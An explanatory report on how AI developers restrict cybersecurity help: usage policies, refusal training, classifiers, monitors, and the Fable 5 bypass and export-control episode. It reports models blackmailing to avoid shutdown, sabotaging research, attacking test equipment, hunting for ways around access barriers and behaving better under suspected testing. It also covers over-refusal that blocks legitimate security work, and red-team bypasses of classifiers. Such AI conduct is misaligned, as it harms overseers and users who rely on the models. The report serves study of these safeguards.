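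Anthropic sometimes blocks work that other models can do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality quickly enough.

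Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The uplift was therefore close to zero, and Anthropic itself called the work routine and defensive. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and accepted that it would also flag more harmless coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Government pressure seems to have made the restrictions tighter than the uplift rule would have required.

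### Where the policy and the classifiers disagree

The server owner in the previous section, who wanted a proof of concept for a flaw in their own machine, complied with the usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Fable's classifiers should still block the request, because writing a proof of concept is exploit development. The table compares how Anthropic's usage policy and its list for Fable's cyber classifiers treat this and other tasks.

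| Task | Usage policy | Intended result from Fable's cyber classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept for one's own server | Allowed | Block (high-risk dual use) |
| Penetration test under a signed contract | Allowed | Block (high-risk dual use) |
| Imitation ransomware to test a client's backups | Allowed, if the research exemption covers malware | Block (prohibited use) |
| Search of one's own code for flaws that other models can't find | Allowed | Block (high-risk dual use) |
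| Reverse engineering of malware | Allowed | No block (benign use) |
| Search of someone else's system, without permission, for flaws that other models can find | Banned | Often no block (low-risk dual use) |
| Getting a bot past another website's captcha | Banned, if it circumvents that site's guardrails or terms | Out of scope |

The classifiers are stricter than the policy in four of these cases. Without the policy's assurance that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", a penetration tester whose requests kept triggering the classifiers might reasonably fear losing her account.

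The last two rows show the opposite problem, that the model may answer requests the policy prohibits. An intruder who looks for an ordinary flaw in a stranger's website breaks the policy, but the request can look just like a site owner's and may well get through. Similarly, Anthropic lists identifying people from public sources as low-risk dual use, but its policy bans doing this to harass them. The classifier may receive only the search request, with no sign of its purpose.

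The labels add to the confusion. The classifier category "prohibited use" includes the red team's imitation ransomware, which the policy appears to permit. "High-risk" describes work such as penetration testing on the operational list, but matters such as medical and legal advice in the policy's section on high-risk use cases. The help page for Opus and Sonnet says the safeguards detect "prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity usage based on our Usage Policy", which could lead a tester to think the policy forbids her work.

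Verification changes only what the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* reminds approved professionals that the usage policy "still applies in full".

### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.2

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks without unblocking the high-risk category. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that Claude Code users could expect around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. If both reductions applied to the same work, Fable 5.2 would block about a sixth as often as Fable 5, but this figure is rough because the Fable 5.2 estimate also covers Anthropic's chat app and its Cowork product.

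The classifiers still block penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests they block. Most of the benefit therefore probably went to programmers whose ordinary work had looked suspicious, while little has changed since July for penetration testers without special access.

Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers have become more accurate or that Anthropic has accepted a smaller safety margin. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would point to better accuracy, but the percentages alone can't confirm that claim.

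The safeguards also affected general coding, at least in the previous version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent with its safeguards on in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1, which has lighter safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent.

### Adding cryptography to the list

The operational list can also grow when models learn to do something new. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026), Anthropic reported that its researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

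More serious findings followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They had informed the government and were withholding their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

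Three days later, Anthropic changed its usage policy on cryptography and extended its classifiers. The new safeguards apply to Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the company plans to show users a separate "cryptanalysis" label when a safeguard affects a request. The safeguards cover research into new attacks on current algorithms, on their post-quantum replacements and on the design of secure communication protocols. Anthropic doesn't intend to restrict adding encryption to an app, finding bugs in cryptography code or replacing outdated settings.

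In July, Anthropic had listed the testing of protocols such as TLS, which secures connections to websites, as low-risk dual use when done for research. Checking whether a server uses TLS correctly should still be acceptable, but looking for a new weakness in the design of TLS itself falls under the new restrictions.

The restriction is in tension with Anthropic's argument for allowing vulnerability finding. In their joint statement, the two companies defended their own cryptographic research on similar grounds: finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. These arguments would also apply to a university cryptographer whom the new safeguards block.

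The best reason to treat cryptography differently is probably that repairs take longer. A maintainer can often fix an ordinary bug with a small update, but replacing a broken algorithm means changing every system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to post-quantum cryptography to take several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many organisations will be slower, and an attacker who learned of a weakness in the meantime could use it against all of them.

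Anthropic expects the new safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on Opus. But very few people work on breaking ciphers, so the safeguards could affect a cryptographer or number theorist far more often than the average user.

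## Training a model to refuse banned requests

Anthropic's operational list guides classifiers, which run separately from the model. Developers also train the model itself to decline banned requests. The model learns this from examples, so its refusals only roughly match the written rule.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The model behaviour policy, not the usage policy, guides this training. OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts fixed rules, called root rules, at the top, followed by OpenAI's adjustable rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that context alone can override. Root rules mostly forbid things, and neither developers nor users can switch them off. The red lines listed at the start of the document include a ban on using OpenAI's models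 to create cyber weapons. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern matters such as teenagers and questions with false premises, not computer attacks.

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, and has final authority over the company's other guidance and training. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read. OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI argues that an instruction as short as "be helpful and safe" would leave the model to decide what to refuse and give people no specific boundary to debate.

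### From a written rule to a trained habit

To train a model to follow a rule against stealing passwords, a developer first writes example requests to which the rule might apply. One person might want the passwords saved on a flatmate's laptop, while another wants to move her own logins to a new password manager. Each request needs a good answer, and often a bad one for contrast. OpenAI's Model Spec includes short pairs of compliant and violating answers, usually to hard requests near an important boundary.

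Training takes thousands of examples, so models write many of them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced a set in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude draft requests based on them. Claude then improved each request, answered it, and rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant section. This final rewrite had the largest effect. A model trained on the finished set misbehaved in about 1 per cent of tests, compared with 19 per cent when the researchers left out the rewrite.

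The developer next adjusts the model's parameters to make the good answers more likely, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers to many requests, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. The grader is often another model, because there are too many answers for people to score.

If the grader consistently makes a mistake, the model will learn it too. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting examples of good behaviour with Anthropic's preference model, a grader from its ordinary training, but this worked worse than using a language model with written instructions. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in those situations. When tests find harmful answers, Anthropic can update its graders so that further training discourages them.

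The developer then adds hard cases to the training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes attacker models that write requests designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI uses some of these attackers to produce training data. It also builds practice environments for agents, some based on records of real use.

Some models can also reason about the rules before they answer, and OpenAI trains its reasoning models to apply its policies this way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra, found hard-to-understand phrases in the model's reasoning. It thought some of them, such as "the cyber model spec classification levels", would make sense to a reader who knew the context. This phrase suggests that Astra sometimes sorts a request into one of OpenAI's categories before answering. But Astra learned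 to do this in training, so it can still misclassify a request.

### From flat refusal to partial help

In 2022, developers typically had people compare pairs of answers, then trained the model to produce the kind people preferred. Anthropic added a method in which a model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles. With either method, developers mostly taught models to choose between answering and refusing. Some models reacted to single words and refused to explain how to "kill" a process, the ordinary term for stopping a program.

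In August 2025, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completion with GPT-5. The model tries to give as much help as it safely can, rather than deciding mainly whether the user seems malicious. The Model Spec has examples from other subjects. In one, a user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and social security numbers of everyone at a company to propose a business partnership. A good answer withholds the private data and suggests another way to approach the company. OpenAI labels a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" a violation. In another, a user asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to a terrorist group, and writing it is a violation even with a disclaimer.

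A model trained this way might decline to write an exploit for the clinic's booking site but explain the type of flaw, how to fix it and how to check whether anyone has exploited it. This would give the site's owner most of what she needs and an attacker much less, although a good explanation of the flaw would still help the attacker.

The Model Spec allows a model to translate, summarise or reformat some restricted material that the user supplies, because the user already has it. The model must not add dangerous details or fix errors in instructions for something illegal. Anthropic draws a similar distinction between analysing malware and debugging it.

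The main weakness of partial help is that harmless parts can add up to something harmful. OpenAI warns that a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into an attack. A model that has access to only one of those sessions may have no reason to refuse.

### Why the habit differs from the rule

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. The text may be ahead of the training, since OpenAI usually describes the behaviour it wants up to three months in advance. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the text. No set of training examples covers every situation users will create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave badly in a new situation.

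For example, if most of the harmful requests in training mentioned ransomware and most of the harmless ones didn't, the model might learn to refuse any request containing the word. It would do well on requests like those in training, but it might refuse a hospital employee who mentions ransomware when asking how to recover encrypted files, and fail to recognise a harmful request that never uses the word.

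The setting of a request can matter as much as its wording. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model had partly stopped acting as the character Anthropic had trained and was continuing a dramatic story instead.

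A model, like a classifier, can't check what users claim, so better training examples can't teach it which users have permission. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent.

The Model Spec deals with a similar problem in political persuasion, using the example of a 41-year-old father who asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model may give him general arguments and information relevant to his interests, but it shouldn't tailor the persuasion to him, because then anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. The equivalent rule for computer attacks is to give only help that would be acceptable even if the user were lying. This is safer, but it prevents the model from helping with much of a penetration tester's job.

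Agents add another difficulty because their actions can do harm even when everything they write looks harmless. An agent asked to repair a backup might find an administrator's password in a file, use it to log in without permission, and truthfully report that the backup now works. A grader that read only the report would give the agent a good score. OpenAI therefore also scores actions in its tests of agents. Since GPT-5.5, it has added training environments that teach a model to avoid risky actions as well as risky answers.

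### Whether refusals carry over to new situations

Anthropic learned in 2025 that safety training based on conversations doesn't necessarily work for agents. In fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for Claude 4 had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the lack of tool use in this training was largely responsible for Claude's blackmail.

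They then compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
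| Similar scenarios, with the reasons for behaving well | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first attempt worked surprisingly badly, even though every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the test. Adding an explanation of why the assistant resisted helped far more. The advice data worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

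Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. This is risky for a developer because the test stops revealing a general problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

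These scenarios test whether a model does something harmful on its own initiative, not whether it refuses to write malware for a user. Another experiment in the same work is closer to refusal training. The researchers took chats in which users made harmful requests or tried to bypass the safeguards. Without changing the users' messages, they added descriptions of tools the model didn't need and longer background instructions, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. Including these altered chats in the training mixture made behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage scenarios improve faster. The gain was small, but it suggests that refusals learned in varied settings carry over better to new situations.

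For a ban on hacking, this means a developer should train on many kinds of requests and explain the reasons for refusing them. Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one known bypass. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

OpenAI has tested whether restraint carries over to computer security. It used ExploitGym, a test that asks a model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In an earlier incident, agents taking this test had compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model wasn't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4 per cent of these cases, and Astra made none. OpenAI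 had not trained Astra on traps built for this test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

Astra did less well in a test where an agent doing office work met a barrier, such as a message denying access. It looked for a way around the barrier in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards. OpenAI created the test after it had finished training Astra, so the result is good evidence both that the improvement carries over to new situations and that it is incomplete.

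Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 8.83 per cent of tasks. The rate was 0.75 per cent in the original work, which several models had done.

### What Astra refuses without classifiers

OpenAI also measures how well Astra itself follows the company's cybersecurity rules, with the classifiers and other outside safeguards left out. Its cyber safety evaluation gives each conversation or agent run a score from 0, for clearly disallowed, to 1, for safe and allowed. The results come from three kinds of material:

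- "Production chat" combines three sets of real conversations.
- "Synthetic" environments are artificial settings in which an agent can act.
- "Semi-synthetic" environments are also artificial, but OpenAI builds them from records of real use that involved cybersecurity, which makes them much more realistic.

OpenAI gives each set equal weight in its group's average score, whatever the set's size. The table compares these scores with results from a separate test that uses adversarial prompts.

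| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production chat (0 to 1) | 0.928 | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Synthetic agent environments (0 to 1) | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Semi-synthetic agent environments (0 to 1) | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Adversarial cyber prompts refused | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the more realistic agent environments but slightly worse in the other two groups. Conversations can receive scores between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.970 doesn't mean 97 per cent of them were safe. A model that refused everything could also score very well, so these results have to be read alongside a measure of unnecessary refusals. On OpenAI's wider safety tests, Astra handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

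The adversarial test shows a much larger improvement. OpenAI built a fixed set of prompts using attacker models instructed to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Low scores for those earlier models are therefore expected, and the comparison probably exaggerates how much harder Astra is to attack. OpenAI also cautions that the low scores don't represent ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra can't have got its score just by learning patterns in the prompts of the attackers it trained against.

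Even so, about one prompt in twelve succeeded against Astra. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the product has other safeguards, but persistence clearly helps an attacker. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers could adapt over several turns and make repeated attempts, and a model passed only if it withstood all of them. Astra did better than earlier models here too, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

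A high refusal rate can be misleading. GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, refused 87.5 per cent of the fixed cyber prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 per cent. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, including when the request is legitimate.

### A stricter boundary for risky accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with two boundaries for cybersecurity requests. Under the standard one, Astra helps with a range of dual-use work. OpenAI applies a stricter one to accounts it considers higher risk, and for those accounts Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer.

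An account's history partly makes up for the model's inability to see who is asking. A single request to test a login page reveals little, but the account's earlier activity may show a pattern of attacks. OpenAI can use that evidence without making the model stricter for everyone. The Model Spec already allows this kind of variation, since the rules just below the root level can depend on the product and on user characteristics such as age.

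The stricter boundary works only if it is applied to the right accounts. A penetration tester's history can look much like an attacker's, so she may be among the first to lose help with legitimate work. An attacker with a new account has no history, so he would start with the standard boundary unless something else raised suspicion. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards as a whole to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for people doing defensive work.

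## Screening requests and answers while the model runs

When OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with adversarial cyber prompts, about one in twelve got through. Classifiers can block requests that the model fails to refuse, and they can also be stricter than the model. OpenAI uses them to stop people outside its access programme for security professionals from running large-scale vulnerability searches with agents or developing exploit chains.

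### How OpenAI checks a conversation

OpenAI scans the messages in every Astra conversation in two stages. Fast topical classifiers first check whether the content concerns computer security, or biology and chemistry, the other area where the company has safeguards of this kind. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second stage. A request for a soup recipe needs no further checking. The classifiers don't look for bad intentions, so a question about the flaw in the clinic's booking site goes to the second stage whether the site's owner or an intruder wrote it.

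The next stage is a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It compares Astra's answer with a taxonomy of threats, a structured list of harmful kinds of help. If the answer fits a high-risk entry, the system blocks it. A reasoning model is slower and more expensive than a topical classifier, so it makes sense to use it only on the small part of the traffic that concerns a dangerous subject.

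Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so a slow check may finish after they have already read harmful text. OpenAI's activation classifiers help by detecting early signs of harmful content in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. When a classifier detects such signs, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. If the content is harmful, the answer ends there. Otherwise the text resumes, and the user may notice only a short delay.

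OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and uses them for higher-risk cases. It has to train a new set for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The classifiers may catch requests that a text-only filter would miss, since a model has to interpret a disguised request before it can help with it.

Using several checks helps only if they make different mistakes. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers. If it trained both on the same examples, a request that got past one would probably get past the other.

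Astra also has a monitor that checks whether the model itself is doing something nobody asked for, such as transferring sensitive data. It reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end the task. It runs while the agent works and doesn't approve each step in advance, so some harm can happen before it intervenes. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can sometimes review what happened and let the agent continue. Tasks run through the programming interface can't resume once the monitor stops them.

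Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that these checks might also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. The effect on exploit work is much larger. In OpenAI's tests of whether its safeguards get in the way of useful defence, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks that involved writing a proof of concept and 7.4 per cent of the red-teaming tasks under the ordinary safeguards. The server owner whose request complies with OpenAI's usage policy would therefore probably get no more help from Astra than from Fable.

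### Sending the request to a weaker model

Anthropic's classifiers also examine both requests and answers, but when they flag something in Fable, the user usually gets an answer from another model instead of a refusal. At launch, Opus 4.8 took over when the flag concerned cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. Users got a notice each time. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

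This makes false alarms less disruptive. When the classifier flags a programmer's harmless request, the programmer gets a somewhat worse answer but can keep working, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than it could if every flag ended the conversation.

OpenAI had already tried something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how its monitors sent the model's high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.6 Sol, users can instead choose to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model in ChatGPT or Codex.

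Handing high-risk requests to a weaker model protects people only if that model can't do the dangerous task or refuses to. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable would hand over. That is plausible for difficult new exploits, but much less so for everyday vulnerability finding, where Anthropic has to rely on Opus's own safeguards.

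Anthropic also chose to tell users about the switch. One of Fable's safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced AI models, originally gave users no notice. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but users objected, and the company apologised and made it visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. A silent safeguard gives an attacker less information about what triggers it, but it also leaves honest users unable to tell whether the model is bad at the task or being restricted, so they have no reason to report a safeguard that was triggered by mistake.

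### Why most flags are wrong

Attackers make up a tiny share of a popular model's users, so most of the requests that even a very accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

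- The classifier catches 99 malicious requests and misses one.
- It also stops 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999.
- It raises 10,098 flags altogether, and 99 ÷ 10,098 is about 0.0098, so about 1 per cent of its flags are right.

The base rate, which is the proportion of requests that are malicious, is 1 in 10,000 here. The classifier wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless requests, but these far outnumber the 99 per cent of malicious requests it catches, because almost all requests are harmless. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against a user. A developer that closed an account after every flag would ban about a hundred honest people for each attacker.

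Sorting requests by topic first makes each flag more likely to be right. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests concern security, including all 100 malicious ones. If the next check is as accurate as before, it catches 99 of the malicious requests and wrongly stops 199 of the 19,900 harmless ones, or 1 per cent, so about a third of its flags are right. In practice it would probably make more mistakes, because the remaining harmless requests are the ones that look most like attacks.

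The remaining mistakes also all affect the same people. In this example the checks stop only 298 requests in a million, or 0.03 per cent, but someone who does only security work would have one harmless request in a hundred stopped.

Agents make this worse, because a single task can involve many requests. If each of 100 harmless requests had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one interruption would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real errors aren't independent, since requests within a task tend to resemble one another, but a classifier with a low false-flag rate per request can still have a much higher rate per session.

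### The safety margin

Classifiers like these typically score each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests. The table shows this trade-off for the same million requests. The middle row repeats the example above, and the figures in the other two rows are also invented.

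| Threshold | Malicious requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests stopped (of 999,900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Low | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 19 more attackers and blocks about 470 more harmless requests for each one. Lowering it from middle to low catches one more attacker and blocks another 40,001 harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the last attacker could do and how much harm a wrong block causes, which is why it helps to have a weaker model ready to answer blocked requests.

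Anthropic's safety margin is a deliberately low threshold for blocking requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before release, but it didn't want to delay the model until the classifiers were more precise.

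The margin also gives some protection against bypasses. Many bypasses work only on requests that the classifier would otherwise have barely blocked. If the classifier is strict enough to block many harmless requests too, the ones that get through this way are probably harmless. A bypass has to overcome the whole margin to get a dangerous request through.

A developer that reports more blocks may have better detection or a lower threshold for blocking. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models, and acknowledged that they can inconvenience harmless users. Without a count of the harmless requests the safeguards block, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from better detection.

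### Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In one test before the release, Fable was set to block requests that its classifiers flagged instead of handing them to Opus. The classifiers stopped it from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, though nobody tried to evade them. In another pre-release test, an outside partner found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or avoiding detection, even when the partner used 30 publicly known bypass techniques.

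Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic said that preventing such bypasses completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone could use them widely.

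The company also said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every handover to Opus, including the justified ones, so it is an upper bound on total disruption, not a false-positive rate. It covers biology and distillation as well as security. Because attackers are rare, most of the handovers were probably mistakes or part of the safety margin. A security researcher could still lose Fable in most of her sessions even if the average is 5 per cent.

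Security researchers reported roughly this. Besides complaints that Fable wouldn't write secure code or read a blog post, IT and security workers said online that it wouldn't do basic defensive tasks. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes an open letter in which dozens of professionals called the safeguards "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". Anthropic had expected some of this. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate security work would go to Opus.

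Helton (2026), a security professional who does red-team work, had made a similar complaint in April. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how he asked Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A safeguard introduced around the release of Opus 4.7 blocked the question, and he received an error message saying that it appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, which does not forbid asking about Git. False alarms are so common that far more innocent people than guilty ones receive messages like this.

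### The export controls

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called Trump administration officials to share its researchers' report on how they had bypassed Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the decision to cut off access.

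Amazon's motives are unclear, since it is a major investor in Anthropic. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. This suggests that officials approached Amazon, whereas Axios's sources say Amazon called the officials.

Accounts of what happened that Friday also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", which the government did not explain. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had received no earlier warning of such a threat. All of these sources are unnamed and have an interest in how the events are portrayed.

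At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on both models. The controls barred access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, three days after Fable became available, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had used the time to work with Anthropic on Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to test its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt warning of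 significant bypasses. The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Whether the safeguard failed

The administration thought the safeguard had failed. In April, Anthropic had kept its first Mythos-class model from the public because the company lacked strong enough safeguards. It released Fable in June, relying on new classifiers, and researchers got around them within days. Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, so could foreign adversaries. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" and was "overly confident". The source said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

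On this view, what Amazon's researchers obtained matters less than what else the classifiers were blocking. One gap suggests there may be others, and Fable's underlying model is much better at hacking than its competitors. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos's capabilities.

Anthropic believed the bypass had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, agreed after reviewing Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her. She concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day. Moussouris had earlier given technical advice on the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose controls on intrusion software had caused similar trouble for researchers. Willison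 (2026) quotes her argument that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability "without making the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches".

Moussouris also signed the open letter, which describes Mythos-class models as good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop notes that the government placed no restrictions on OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, but criticised the administration for acting without clear rules or consistent standards.

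The evidence that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous is fairly strong, though much of it came through Anthropic. The company ran the comparison with weaker models and chose Moussouris as a reviewer. It also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Axios's sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, but they didn't identify anything Fable had done that weaker models couldn't.

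Both sides could be partly right because of the safety margin. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case, one of the tasks its classifiers block out of caution although they are unlikely to be dangerous. The classifier did fail, because it let through something it was supposed to stop, but Anthropic had made the margin large so that a failure of this size would do little harm.

A regulator could still reasonably want to know whether the same method went any further, and there was no agreed scale for answering that quickly. Removing the model from everyone within hours is harder to justify, because the defenders who relied on it lost it too, while attackers could still use the weaker models that found the same flaws.

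### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure is for one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block an unfamiliar one.

A request that the classifier catches goes to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus's own safeguards block the request, the user may still get much the same help. The new classifier therefore did more to restore the safety margin, and probably the government's confidence, than to keep these findings from attackers.

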